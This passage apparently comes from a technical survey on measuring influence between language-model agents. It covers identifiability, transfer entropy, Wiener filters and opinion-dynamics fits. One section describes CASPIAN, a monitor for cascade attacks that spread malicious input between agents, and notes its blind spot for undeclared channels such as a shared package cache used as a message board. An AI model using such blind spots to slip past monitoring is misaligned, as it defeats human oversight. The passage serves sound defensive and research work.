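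If there are fewer sources than agents, a network can be recovered only if the number of unknown links and input routes into each node is no greater than the total number of injections and independent noise sources. In the chain, the communication graph gives each agent exactly one sender, so one injection of known size at the planner is enough. Dividing the coder's total response by the planner's gives a planner-to-coder gain of 0.95/1.19 = 0.8, and dividing the reviewer's by the coder's gives a coder-to-reviewer gain of 0.48/0.95 = 0.5. The planner's response exceeds the original pulse by 0.19, so the gain from the reviewer back to the planner is 0.19/0.48 = 0.4. However, the star produces the same three totals. If the planner actually reaches the reviewer through an undeclared file and the coder has no influence on the reviewer, this calculation will still give a coder-to-reviewer gain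 of 0.5.

Having few inputs also makes it hard to know whether an experiment will work, because that depends on the network the experiment is supposed to discover. Weerts and colleagues give an example with three nodes, where one input enters nodes 1 and 3 and another enters node 2. If node 1 drives node 2 and node 2 drives node 3, the data determine all six possible links. If node 1 drives node 3 and node 3 drives node 2, the data do not, because nodes 1 and 3 respond only to the first input, so either could be driving node 2.

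The opposite arrangement is to inject signals at every agent but measure only some. *Identifiability of dynamical networks with partial node measurements* (Hendrickx, Gevers and Bazanella, 2018) shows which agents to measure when the possible links are known. An agent that receives messages but sends none must be measured, because it doesn't affect any other agent's output. If the agents form a single loop, measuring any one of them is enough.

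The three-agent pipeline is such a loop. Suppose the experimenter scores only the reviewer, and its total responses to injections at the planner, coder and reviewer are 0.48, 0.60 and 1.19. The gain from planner to coder is then 0.48/0.60 = 0.8, and the gain from coder to reviewer is 0.60/1.19 ≈ 0.5. The loop gain is 1 − 1/1.19 ≈ 0.16, so the gain from reviewer to planner is 0.16/(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.4. This would be useful if reviews were easy to score and programs were not, but here the injections must have known sizes.

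For networks in general, Hendrickx and colleagues require that, for each agent that sends messages, every receiver has a route to a measured agent and no two of these routes share an agent. A measured receiver counts as its own route. If a planner sends tasks to five coders, at least five agents in the pipeline must therefore be measured.

This rule works for almost all values of the gains, but the exceptions matter for language models. Suppose a planner sends tasks to two coders, two reviewers read both programs, and the experimenter measures only the reviewers. The experimenter can recover the planner's gains unless both reviewers weigh the two coders in the same proportion, in which case their responses supply only one equation for two unknown gains. Equal proportions would be a coincidence in a physical network, but could easily occur when two reviewers share the same model and prompt.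 Giving the reviewers different prompts, or measuring a coder, would avoid the problem.

*Single module identifiability in linear dynamic networks with partial excitation and measurement* (2020) covers individual links in networks where some nodes receive no injected signal and others are not measured. *Identifiability in Dynamic Acyclic Networks with Partial Excitations and Measurements* (2022) covers the same setting for networks without loops.

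### Recovering only the pattern of links

A safety team may need to know only which agents influence which, and not the gains. *Fundamental limitations of network reconstruction* (Angulo, Moreno and colleagues, 2016) proves that, in general, this does not take less informative data. The data must satisfy the same condition, persistent excitation, whether the goal is to recover the strengths of the links, their signs or only their pattern. Persistent excitation means that the possible influences on each node vary independently enough for the data to separate them.

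Suppose that in every run the reviewer's score changes by half as much as the planner's, and the coder's next score changes by 0.8 times as much as the planner's. If a is the gain from planner to coder and b is the gain from reviewer to coder, any values that satisfy a + 0.5b = 0.8 fit the data. The planner could be the only influence (a = 0.8, b = 0), the reviewer could be (a = 0, b = 1.6), or both could contribute (a = 0.6, b = 0.4). The data therefore can't determine the gains or whether either link exists. A link can be very weak without being absent, so data that don't determine the strengths of the links usually don't determine which links exist either. In particular, a single steady-state experiment generally recovers no property of the network.

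Prior knowledge can supply the gap between strong and weak links. Suppose the experimenter knows that every real link has a strength between 0.6 and 1, positive or negative, and that everything else is within 0.05 of zero. The only solution left is a link from planner to coder with a strength between 0.775 and 0.825, so the pattern of links is certain even though the exact strength is not. The gap must actually exist in the pipeline, because weak links still affect the data even if the experimenter decides to ignore them.

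The pattern of links is in one respect easier to recover than their strengths. Angulo and colleagues model each influence as a strength multiplied by a coupling function, which describes how the effect depends on the states of the two nodes. Recovering the strengths requires knowing these functions exactly. With persistent excitation, the pattern of links between different nodes can still be recovered under some uncertainty about the functions, as long as influences act in pairs. They left open how much is lost under general nonlinear uncertainty. Nobody can write down the coupling function of a language model, so this is a reason to trust a recovered link more than its fitted strength.

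### How well a pipeline fits the assumptions

Separate inputs are the easiest requirement for a pipeline to meet. The experimenter controls the code and can change one agent's message without changing anything else. This is rarely possible with genes in a cell, one of the main applications these methods were built for. But the measured signal is one number, and the message is a whole text. An edit that makes a plan favour a certain library may also make it sound more urgent, and the coder may respond to the urgency. That response bypasses the planner's measured score, so P is no longer diagonal and false links can appear, as they did when the reviewer read the user's request. A sensible check is to repeat the experiment with several differently worded injections. If the recovered links change with the wording, the inputs are probably not as separate as the method requires.

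Linearity can hold only approximately, but an experimenter can test it in two ways. Doubling an injection should double the responses, and injecting at two agents together should produce the sum of the responses to each injection alone. A coder agent that changes library only when the planner and the reviewer both recommend it would fail the second test and violate the assumption that influences are pairwise.

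Time-invariance is probably the hardest assumption to defend. Contexts grow each round, so an early plan becomes a smaller share of the text an agent reads. An agent's job also changes, as when a coder writes a program in round one and then may spend the later rounds making small repairs. The simplest check is to make the same injection in rounds one and three and compare the effects in rounds two and four.

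If the responses differ, the experimenter can give each round its own table of gains. This requires an injection at every agent in every round except the last, so three agents and five rounds need 12 different injections instead of 3. This is possible in a pipeline because the experimenter can restart it from the same prompts and files as often as the budget allows.

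## Inferring influence from logs alone

Someone investigating a failed run often has only the log and can no longer inject anything. The log can still contain evidence of influence, because agents choose their words partly at random and the analyst can check whether other agents' outputs follow these small variations. Weerts and colleagues showed that this variation can stand in for injections if it is independent between agents. Agents set to always write their most likely text produce much less variation.

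### Comparing two predictions

Granger causality, a method from econometrics, tests whether one series helps to predict another. To find out whether agent A influences agent C, the analyst fits two regressions. One predicts C's next value from C's own past, and the other uses A's past as well. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, give the standard index:

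F = ln(residual variance without A's past / residual variance with it)

The index is zero if adding A's past does not reduce the residual variance. If it cuts the variance from 1.00 to 0.80, the index is ln(1.00/0.80) = ln 1.25 ≈ 0.223.

Transfer entropy measures the same kind of help without assuming a linear model:

TE(A→C) = I(C_next ; A_past | C_past)

The letter I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The bar means that C's past is already known. For Gaussian (bell-curved) variables, uncertainty is half the logarithm of the variance plus a constant, so the transfer entropy is half the Granger index. Barnett and colleagues prove that this relation holds for any number of jointly Gaussian variables. In the example, the transfer entropy is 0.112 nats, or 0.161 bits.

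When the data are not Gaussian, transfer entropy can detect effects that a linear regression misses. For example, a coder's programs might vary more in length after a harsh review while their average length stays the same. However, transfer entropy is harder to estimate, because the analyst needs the probabilities of combinations of values instead of a few variances.

Both methods can also condition on other agents, which means including those agents' past in both predictions. In the pipeline of planner, coder and reviewer, the planner's past helps to predict the reviewer, but it adds nothing once both regressions include the coder's past. Conditioning on every other agent is therefore an attempt to isolate direct influence.

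Barnett and colleagues caution that only perturbing a system can identify its physical causal structure unambiguously. Some work on agents uses the label "Granger-style" for tests that remove a message and rerun the receiver, but those tests are interventions, which a later section covers.

### The Wiener filter

Materassi and Salapaka developed a related approach that uses the multivariate Wiener filter, which gives the best linear estimate of one signal from the complete records of all the others, including later values. In the procedure from *Exact Topology Reconstruction of Radial Dynamical Systems* (2017), the analyst computes the filter for each agent and draws a link to every other agent whose entry in the filter is not zero. *A Reconstruction algorithm for an unknown network* (2010) relates the zero entries to the inverse of the cross-spectral density matrix, which describes how strongly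 each pair of signals varies together at each frequency.

The procedure links an agent to its parents (the agents that influence it directly), its children (the agents it influences directly) and its co-parents (the other parents of its children). Children appear because an effect is evidence about its cause. The reason for co-parents is less obvious. Suppose a planner and a security adviser work independently, and a coder's output is the sum of theirs plus noise, with all three sources having a variance of 1. The best estimate of the planner's signal is

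0.5 × (coder − adviser)

The adviser's signal helps estimate the planner's only when combined with the coder's. The analyst can then subtract the adviser's contribution from the coder's signal and see more clearly what the planner contributed. The filter therefore links the planner and the adviser, although neither influences the other.

In a network where every link runs both ways, the procedure adds a link between any two agents that share a neighbour. An orchestrator that exchanges messages with five workers has five real links, but the filter returns all 15 possible ones. *Learning the Exact Topology of Undirected Consensus Networks* (2017) shows two different networks that produce the same filter graph, and proposes a pruning step to remove the surplus links. *Physics Informed Topology Learning in Networks of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2018) splits each filter entry into contributions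 from children, parents and co-parents. It uses the filter's phase, which describes how the filter shifts each frequency in time, to identify links that appear only because two agents are co-parents.

The links have no direction. An analyst who wants directions can restrict the filter to earlier values, which turns the method into Granger causality conditioned on every other agent. The unrestricted filter is more useful for producing a shortlist of candidate links, which should include all the real ones if the measurements are good and there are no hidden nodes.

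### A common cause, a copy and a joint effect

Suppose a planner's output reaches a coder after one round and a tester after two, and the coder and tester never exchange anything. The planner's outputs are independent from round to round, with a variance of 1. Each receiver follows them with a gain of 1 and adds its own noise, with a variance of 0.25. The tester's past doesn't help predict its next value, so the error variance is 1.25. Adding the coder's past cuts it to 0.45, because the coder has just responded to the plan that the tester is about to receive. The Granger index from coder to tester is therefore 1.02, over four times the index in the first example, even though the coder has no influence on the tester. The index from tester to coder is zero, so the false link appears to run in only one direction.

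Conditioning on the planner, the common cause, removes the false link. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) derives a similar result for directed trees, in which one source reaches different branches after different delays. Without appropriate conditioning, transfer entropy produces many false links in these trees. Conditioning requires a log of the common cause, which the analyst may not have if the cause is, for example, a base model that both agents share.

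It might seem safest to condition on everything in the log, but this can hide real links. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, derive how much is lost in a linear system:

Granger value = true response × (1 − ρ²)

The Granger value here is the proportional rise in error variance when the analyst drops the source from the regression. The true response is the squared gain times the source's variance, divided by the variance of the receiver's noise. With several agents in the model, ρ² is the share of the source's variance that the other variables in the regression can predict.

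In the first example, dropping A's past raised C's error variance from 0.80 to 1.00, a 25% increase. Suppose A is uncorrelated with C's own past, and a summariser restates A's messages in the same round, closely enough to predict 90% of A's variance. C never reads the summaries. If both regressions include the summariser, dropping A raises the error variance by only 2.5%, and the index falls from 0.223 to 0.025, although A affects C as much as before. If the summariser copied A perfectly, the index would be zero. Testing each agent without the other returns A's index to 0.223 but gives the summariser an index of 0.198, and the analyst cannot tell which of the two C was reading.

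Cattafesta and colleagues prove that conditioning on more variables can only widen the gap by which the Granger value falls below the response. In a simulated chain of eight cells that passed a disturbance downstream, delayed copies in the later cells hid 36.6% of the response at its peak. In brain scans of ten people, the Granger value was 39.4% below the response when the researchers conditioned only on the receiving region, and 73.0% below it when they also conditioned on all the other variables. Agents that quote and summarise each other create many delayed copies too. Dividing the Granger value by 1 − ρ² corrects for the loss, but the correction becomes unreliable as ρ approaches 1, where it is most needed.

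Other influences appear only when the analyst considers two sources together. Suppose a coder changes library when exactly one of two advisers recommends it, an exclusive or (XOR) rule. If each adviser recommends it half the time, independently of the other, then one adviser's view alone doesn't help predict what the coder will do. Every pairwise transfer entropy is zero, yet the two views together determine the coder's choice, which is one bit of information. Conditioned on the second adviser's view, the transfer entropy from the first adviser to the coder is one bit. A linear regression misses both links, even with both advisers in it, unless the analyst adds an interaction term.

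Few agents follow an exact XOR rule. A more plausible case is a coder that changes library only when both advisers recommend it. Pairwise tests detect this influence, but they measure only 0.31 bits from each adviser, while the two together supply 0.81 bits.

### Permutation tests and drift

Influence scores estimated from a short log are usually above zero even for unrelated agents, so an analyst needs to know how high a score chance can produce. Statisticians know the large-sample distribution of the Granger index, but Barnett and colleagues knew of no such general result for transfer entropy. Researchers therefore often use a permutation test. They shuffle the source agent's series in time and recompute the score, perhaps 200 times. If the real score is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones, they report a link.

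Shuffling destroys any gradual change in the source as well as the link between the two agents, but the test assumes that it destroys only the link. Suppose two agents never interact, but both cite documentation in 90% of rounds in the first half of a long run and in 10% of rounds in the second half. Within each half, their choices are independent. The source's last choice still helps to predict the target's next one, because it is evidence of which half the run is in. The transfer entropy is about 0.09 bits in each direction, while shuffled copies score close to zero. With enough rounds, the test will therefore report influence in both directions.

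Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. Their agents were simple programs that learn by trial and error, not language models, and each took fewer random actions as training went on. In each of two games, they tested 2,000 pairs of agents drawn from separate runs, so neither agent in a pair could have influenced the other. A sound test at the 5% level should wrongly flag about 5% of these pairs.

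| Treatment of the 12,000-round series | False links, social dilemma | False links, coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffle | 100% | 99.95% |
| Slide the source along in time, wrapping its end to the start | 100% | 98.2% |
| Discard the first 8,000 rounds, then shuffle | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Condition on training time | 5.05% | 8.55% |
| Shuffle only within blocks of time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

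Sliding the series keeps its trend but moves it to the wrong part of the run, so it fails for the same reason as ordinary shuffling. Shuffling within blocks works because the agents' behaviour changes little inside a block, so the shuffled copies keep the trend. In the example with two halves, copies shuffled within each half would also score about 0.09 bits, so the real pair would no longer stand out.

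The block shuffle also found more of the links the researchers planted. At one link strength in the social dilemma, it detected 82.5% of them, against 58.0% for conditioning on training time. But with four learners in the social dilemma instead of one, it flagged 9.80% of unrelated pairs, and none of the other remedies brought that rate down to 5% either. It can also miss real influence that builds up slowly, because the shuffled copies retain that influence too.

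Drift is likely in a pipeline because contexts grow and drafts converge on a final version. A run of five rounds is too short to divide into blocks. If the log covers many runs of the same task, the analyst can instead pair the planner's series from one run with the coder's series from another. This preserves each round's usual level and breaks only the connection between the planner and the coder within a run.

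### Monitoring agents for attacks

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) applies conditional transfer entropy to teams of language-model agents while they run. It is designed to detect cascade attacks, in which a malicious input to one agent spreads to others. The system tracks four channels: messages, shared memory, tool use, and execution data such as response time, token counts and errors. For each sender, receiver, channel and turn, it estimates how much the sender's current signal explains about the receiver's current signal beyond what the receiver's history in that channel explains. To keep the estimation fast, the system converts each signal to ranks and treats the ranks as Gaussian, so it needs only covariances.

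CASPIAN starts from a graph of possible links, with an arrow wherever one agent could affect another through at least one channel, and discards any event that does not fit the graph. It can therefore estimate how strongly agents use the routes in the graph, but it cannot discover a missing one, such as the package cache that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. Venkatesh and colleagues call the influence it estimates "trace-conditioned", meaning that it describes prediction within a log, not the result of an intervention.

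The CASPIAN evaluation ran 727 scenarios, 169 of them benign, in each of four multi-agent frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI, MetaGPT and LLM Debate), which gave 2,908 traces. The agents used GPT-5.4, an older model by late 2026, and worked in teams that the paper describes as small to moderate. On AutoGen, CASPIAN reached an AUROC of 0.942. AUROC is the probability that a random attack trace scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best competing detector scored 0.818, and a language model that read the full trace scored 0.811. When the agents used five other models, CASPIAN's AUROC on AutoGen ranged from 0.861 to 0.949. Its result on LLM Debate is less certain, because the paper reports 0.915 in one comparison and 0.875 in another.

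Conditioning on the receiver's history contributed much of this accuracy. CASPIAN scored 0.906 across all frameworks. Replacing its measure with mutual information that ignored the receiver's history lowered the score to 0.797, and using only signal similarity lowered it to 0.748. Restricting CASPIAN to messages lowered the score to 0.806, so memory, tools and execution data also provided evidence that the messages lacked.

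Once CASPIAN detects an attack, it identifies three agents. The origin has the strongest outgoing influence when the attack begins, the amplifier sends the most influence relative to what it receives, and the bridge both receives and sends a lot of influence. The table shows how often these choices were correct on one of the two benchmarks, TAMAS.

| Agent named correctly | AutoGen | CrewAI | LLM Debate |
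|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 86.0% | 79.4% | 74.3% |
| Amplifier | 80.7% | 75.6% | 72.2% |
| Bridge | 73.4% | 72.5% | 68.0% |
| All three | 50.9% | 43.5% | 36.4% |

Results on the other benchmark, ACIArena, were slightly lower, with bridges at 65.0% to 72.0%. Bridges are hard to identify because a busy hub also receives and sends a lot, whether or not it passes on the attack.

These results are useful for a security monitor, but they are weaker evidence that the individual links are right, because an attack could raise scores throughout the team and still be easy to detect. The correct answers for the three roles come from attack specifications and execution logs, so they show where malicious content went and which agents reused it, but not whether changing one agent's output would have changed another's. CASPIAN also conditions only on the receiver's own history. If a planner's message affects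 both the coder and the tester in the same turn, this common cause can raise the score of a link between those two if the graph allows one.

### Using a language model to measure surprise

CASPIAN reduces text to short lists of numbers before it compares signals. In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) avoid that step with a measure called semantic transfer entropy. They give a conversation to a language model and record the probability it assigns to each word fragment of a speaker's next message. They then repeat the calculation with the conversation intact, but block the model's attention from that message to the other speaker's recent turns. Semantic transfer entropy is the average drop in log probability, in bits per fragment.

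In one experiment, GPT-5-nano wrote 3,000 conversations of 20 turns between two speakers who began with opposing views. The prompt made each speaker either flexible or rigid. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from a different family, supplied the probabilities used to measure how much one speaker's turns revealed about the other's next message. In mixed pairs, the flexible speaker's turns gave 0.51 bits of information about the rigid speaker's next message, against 0.45 bits in the other direction. The difference is small compared with the variation between conversations, but two other small models reproduced it. However, GPT-5-nano wrote each dialogue in a single response, so the two speakers were characters in one text rather than separately running agents.

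The other tests used conversations between people. In 300 dialogues where one person asked another to donate to charity, the persuader's turns gave 1.70 bits of information about the other person's replies, while those replies gave 0.05 bits about the persuader's turns. Scores were lower when persuaders told personal stories. Goodall and colleagues do not conclude that stories persuade less. A story can change someone's mind without making the wording of the reply easier to predict, and the same could happen when a reviewer's comment changes a coder's design.

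Copied text also makes this measure less reliable. If a third agent has quoted the source, the model can still read the quotation when the source's own turns are blocked, so the score falls. Goodall and colleagues say the score can be read causally only if behaviour is stable over the conversation, there are no hidden common causes, and the model predicts the text adequately. Where these conditions are in doubt, they recommend treating the score only as a measure of prediction.

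### Coordination among ten guessing agents

Transfer entropy assigns influence to one source at a time, so pairwise tests miss the XOR rule. Partial information decomposition instead divides what several sources reveal about a target into separate parts. Information is unique if only one source has it, redundant if several have it, and synergistic if it is available only from the sources together (Riedl and Rosas, 2026, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*). The information in the XOR rule is purely synergistic. The number of parts grows so quickly with the number of sources that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more, so researchers usually analyse pairs or triplets. They must also choose a definition of redundancy, and no definition suits every case.

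*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used this approach on groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They exchanged no messages and did not know the size of the group, so any influence between them had to pass through that shared feedback. Each game ended when the group succeeded, so game lengths varied. Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts: plain instructions, instructions with a different persona for each agent, and personas plus advice to think about what the others might guess.

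One test measured the synergistic information that two agents' current guesses carried about their next guesses, with each guess reduced to high or low. In 32% of groups, the typical pair scored significantly above shuffled data. Another test checked whether the group's total error predicted its own next value better than the combined predictive power of the individual guesses. Only about 3.5% of groups passed at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. The combined result over all groups was still highly significant, which can happen when many groups show a slight effect in the same direction. An effect that small is of little use for diagnosing a single group.

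Advice to think about the others had a clearer effect on triplets. Three agents' guesses together carried information about the group's next error under that prompt, but not under the other two, after the time trend was removed. Riedl assigned the prompts, so this is good evidence that the wording changed the groups' behaviour. The wording did not significantly change how often they succeeded. The scores give little information about which agent affected which, and Riedl does not claim causal direction beyond the order of events in time.

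Guesses drift in this game because a sensible guesser makes smaller and smaller adjustments. Riedl removed this drift in two ways, which gave opposite results in a check of pairwise synergy that sorted guesses into three levels. When he subtracted a straight-line trend from each agent's guesses, groups with plain or persona prompts showed significant synergy (p = 0.0004 and p = 0.000003), while groups told to think about the other agents did not (p = 0.991). When he instead subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that just halve the remaining range, only the groups told to think about the other agents showed significant synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the simulated baseline stricter, and it matches the task more closely than a straight line. But few pipelines have a task simple enough to specify how uncoordinated agents would behave.

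## Fitting opinion-dynamics models to deliberating agents

Riedl could simulate uncoordinated agents because guessing a number has an obvious strategy, which arguing about a diagnosis or a policy lacks. For such arguments, an analyst can assume a rule for how an agent revises its opinion after reading the others', and estimate its few parameters from the log. Such rules come from opinion dynamics, a branch of the social sciences. Friedkin and Johnsen, who devised one of them, measured influence between people by asking them to distribute chips among those they had interacted with, according to *Randomized opinion dynamics over networks* (2018). Fitting a rule to recorded opinions lets an analyst estimate influence without asking the participants.

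Assuming an update rule makes short runs useful, because a few rounds can be enough to determine the rule's small number of parameters. But if the rule omits something that moves the agents, its effect will be wrongly attributed to the factors the rule includes.

### Three rules for revising an opinion

Let x_i(t) be agent i's opinion in round t, such as the probability it gives to one disease. Under the DeGroot rule, which dates from 1974, each agent moves part of the way towards every agent it reads:

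x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + α Σ_j [x_j(t) − x_i(t)]

The sum covers the agents whose messages agent i reads, and α is the gain of each link. If α is 0.25, an agent at 0.6 that reads one agent at 0.8 moves to 0.65. In a well-connected group, this averaging usually ends in consensus.

The Friedkin-Johnsen rule adds a pull back towards the agent's own starting opinion:

x_i(t+1) = λ {x_i(t) + α Σ_j [x_j(t) − x_i(t)]} + (1 − λ) x_i(0)

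Here λ is the agent's susceptibility to influence. An agent with λ = 1 follows the DeGroot rule, and one with λ = 0 keeps its starting opinion. For values in between, the agents can settle on different opinions.

Both rules only take averages, so no opinion can rise above the highest starting opinion or fall below the lowest. Pokharel and Dantu observed deliberations that break this limit. In one run, three agents began with nearly identical beliefs, and the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93. The DeGroot rule predicts almost no movement there. They therefore gave each agent a hidden anchor b_i, an opinion that pulls on the agent in every round and need not match anything it has written:

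x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + α Σ_j [x_j(t) − x_i(t)] + β_i [b_i − x_i(t)]

Setting β_i to zero gives the DeGroot rule, and placing the anchor at the starting opinion gives the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, explain that the fixed opinion in the Friedkin-Johnsen rule is traditionally the starting opinion but may come from another source, such as the media. In the linear model with the table of gains W, an anchor acts like a constant injection, even though no one applied one.

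### The least-squares fit

The anchor rule multiplies two unknowns, β_i and b_i, which ordinary linear regression cannot handle. Pokharel and Dantu replace the product with a single unknown, γ_i = β_i b_i. The change from one round to the next is then

change = α × gap − β_i × own opinion + γ_i

where the gap is the sum of the differences between the neighbours' opinions and the agent's own. This equation is linear in α, β_i and γ_i. Suppose an agent with one neighbour produces this noise-free log:

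| Own opinion | Neighbour's opinion | Gap | Change by next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.64 | 0.54 | −0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Each row is an equation, starting with 0.24 = 0.20α − 0.40β + γ. Subtracting the middle row from the other two removes γ and leaves

0.18 = 0.30α + 0.24β

0.01 = 0.20α − 0.06β

The solution is α = 0.2 and β = 0.5. The top row then gives γ = 0.4, so the anchor is γ/β = 0.8.

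Real logs contain noise, so no set of values satisfies every row. The analyst stacks the rows for all agents, rounds and diseases, and for several runs if available, and chooses the values that minimize the sum of squared errors. The division can put an anchor below 0 or above 1, so Pokharel and Dantu move each estimated anchor to the nearest valid set of probabilities.

When the pull is weak, dividing by β turns small errors in γ into large errors in the anchor. In the example, an error of 0.02 in γ moves the anchor from 0.80 to 0.84 or 0.76. If β were 0.05, γ would be 0.04, and the same error would put the anchor at 1.20 or 0.40. If β were zero, the anchor would have no effect on the data and any position would fit. Moving an estimate of 1.20 to 1, the nearest valid probability, hides the problem because the failed estimate then looks like a firm belief.

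Pokharel and Dantu measured this uncertainty by refitting each run 1,000 times on random resamples of its steps. β averaged about 0.35 for all three models, but the median 95% interval for an agent's β was 0.61 wide with Llama-3.1-70B, 1.06 with Qwen3-32B and 1.15 with gpt-oss-20b. The interval included zero for 46%, 73% and 87% of agents respectively. A single five-round run is therefore often not enough to show that an agent has an anchor, let alone where it is.

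### Peer influence or a built-in opinion

Two agents that move closer together may be persuading each other, or both may be drifting towards a built-in opinion they acquired in training. Suppose they start at 0.2 and 0.8, and each moves halfway to a built-in opinion of 0.5. They end the round at 0.35 and 0.65. If they had no built-in opinion and each moved a quarter of the way towards the other, they would end at the same values.

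| Starting opinions | Each moves halfway to 0.5 | Each moves a quarter of the way to the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.35 and 0.65 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.55 and 0.65 | 0.65 and 0.75 |

Running the first pair for longer does not help, because both accounts predict that the agents will be at 0.425 and 0.575 after the next round, and their predictions remain identical in later rounds. Mixtures of the two also fit, as long as 2α + β = 0.5. The data lack excitation because each agent is always twice as far from the other agent as it is from 0.5, so the two possible causes never vary separately.

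Starting the agents at 0.6 and 0.8 separates the two accounts, since the agent at 0.6 moves down in one and up in the other. But an analyst who does not know the built-in opinion needs both pairs of starting points, because movement to 0.65 and 0.75 would also fit agents that go halfway to a built-in opinion of 0.7. The two runs together rule out that explanation, since the built-in opinion would have to be 0.5 in one run and 0.7 in the other.

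Varied starting points help only if the fitted rule has a term for a built-in opinion. If two agents ignore each other and drift towards the same built-in opinion at a rate β, a least-squares fit of the DeGroot rule gives α = β/2 wherever they start. In the example, the estimate is 0.25 from either pair of starting points and from both together. The resulting graph has two false links, and the only sign of the error is the poor fit to the run that started at 0.6 and 0.8.

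In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) varied the starting opinions of both agents in a pair across five positions, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The agents discussed 12 statements, on subjects from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi, for five rounds. The researchers measured every opinion with both the statement and its negation, which separates a built-in opinion from a habit of agreeing with whatever the question asserts. Negating the statement reverses the answer that a built-in opinion favours, but an agent with the habit still agrees.

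In most of the six models tested, the built-in opinion moved agents more than the other agent did. The fitted built-in opinions largely matched the answers the models gave when prompted alone. When one model, Mixtral, was fine-tuned on messages with a given stance on climate change, the opinion its agents converged on shifted accordingly. This is good evidence that the fitted term reflects something in the model, because changing the model changed the term.

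### Three agents in a ring

Pokharel and Dantu ran each of ten diagnosis cases three times with each of three models, for 90 runs, and fitted a single α for all the links in the ring. For the held-out test, they fitted each rule to two runs of a case and predicted the round-to-round changes in the third. The table gives R², the share of the variation in those changes that a rule accounts for. A negative value means predicting the average change every time would have worked better.

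| Model | DeGroot, fitted runs | Friedkin-Johnsen, fitted runs | Anchor, fitted runs | DeGroot, held-out | Friedkin-Johnsen, held-out | Anchor, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

The anchor rule necessarily fits best on the runs used for fitting, because it adds as many as 42 adjustable parameters per agent, one for each disease. On held-out runs, it was clearly best only with Llama, where it predicted best in eight of the ten cases. With Qwen, it was best in seven cases, but a few bad predictions made its average worse than the DeGroot rule's. With gpt-oss, it was best in only two.

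The anchor rule might have worked better with fewer parameters. All three agents ran the same model with the same instructions, so there is no obvious reason for their anchors to differ. Sharing one anchor per case among the agents would require a third as many anchor values.

The Llama result shows that something other than averaging moves the agents, and that it recurs from run to run. This could be a built-in opinion, but an agent might also become more confident when it reads a message from a neighbour who agrees with it, which would explain how three agents near 0.60 could all climb towards 0.93. In that case the neighbour's message would cause the rise, but the fit would attribute it to the anchor because the rule models peer influence only as averaging. Pokharel and Dantu describe the anchor as inferred, and say that reading it as the model's internal belief is an interpretation.

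The evidence for influence between the agents is weaker. The 95% interval for α excluded zero in 73% of runs with Llama, 53% with Qwen and 50% with gpt-oss. α is hard to estimate when agents start with similar opinions, because it multiplies the gap between those opinions, which is already close to zero.

### Thirty agents and eight rules

Probine and colleagues compared eight rules on their simulated debates among 30 agents:

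- the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen rules, each with and without homophily, which gives more weight to neighbours with similar opinions;
- the Friedkin-Johnsen rule plus a bias term, again with and without homophily;
- two rules with a bias term and no influence between agents, one of which also includes a pull towards the starting opinion.

The bias term is a single built-in opinion that all the agents share. For each combination of model and topic, the researchers fitted the rules to 24 runs and used them to predict 8 others.

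Adding the bias term cut the accumulated error in the group's average opinion by 81% to 88% with Llama-3.1-8B and by 56% to 66% with Qwen3-VL-8B. The exception was Gemma-3-4b on climate change, where the error rose slightly. The term hardly changed the error in the spread of opinions, so it mainly helps predict how the group's average opinion will move.

The Friedkin-Johnsen rule, which adds a pull towards starting opinions, predicted about as well as the DeGroot rule. For several combinations of model and topic, a rule with no influence between agents best predicted the average or the overall distribution of opinions. With Llama, the fitted weight on neighbours was between 0.004 and 0.036, compared with 0.26 to 0.31 on the bias. With Qwen, the weight on neighbours was higher, at 0.05 to 0.17.

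Some of this bias could come from using the score of an agent's stance prompt as its opinion until it first posts. If posts tend to score higher than prompts that express the same stance, every agent will appear to shift in the same direction at the start.

Probine and colleagues also tested whether each link needs its own weight. They fixed one graph for Gemma on vaccines and another for Llama on climate change, then compared separate weights for every link with equal weights for all of an agent's neighbours. Separate weights brought no consistent gain. They lowered the error on the fitted runs by about 3%. On new runs, the error in the average opinion fell from 0.207 to 0.192 for Gemma but rose from 0.249 to 0.310 for Llama.

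In the main experiments, the fitted weight on neighbours was only about 0.02 for both of these combinations. There was hardly any peer influence to divide among the links, so we can't conclude that they are all equally strong. Qwen on vaccines, with a weight of 0.17, would have been more informative.

### Why the Friedkin-Johnsen rule did better elsewhere

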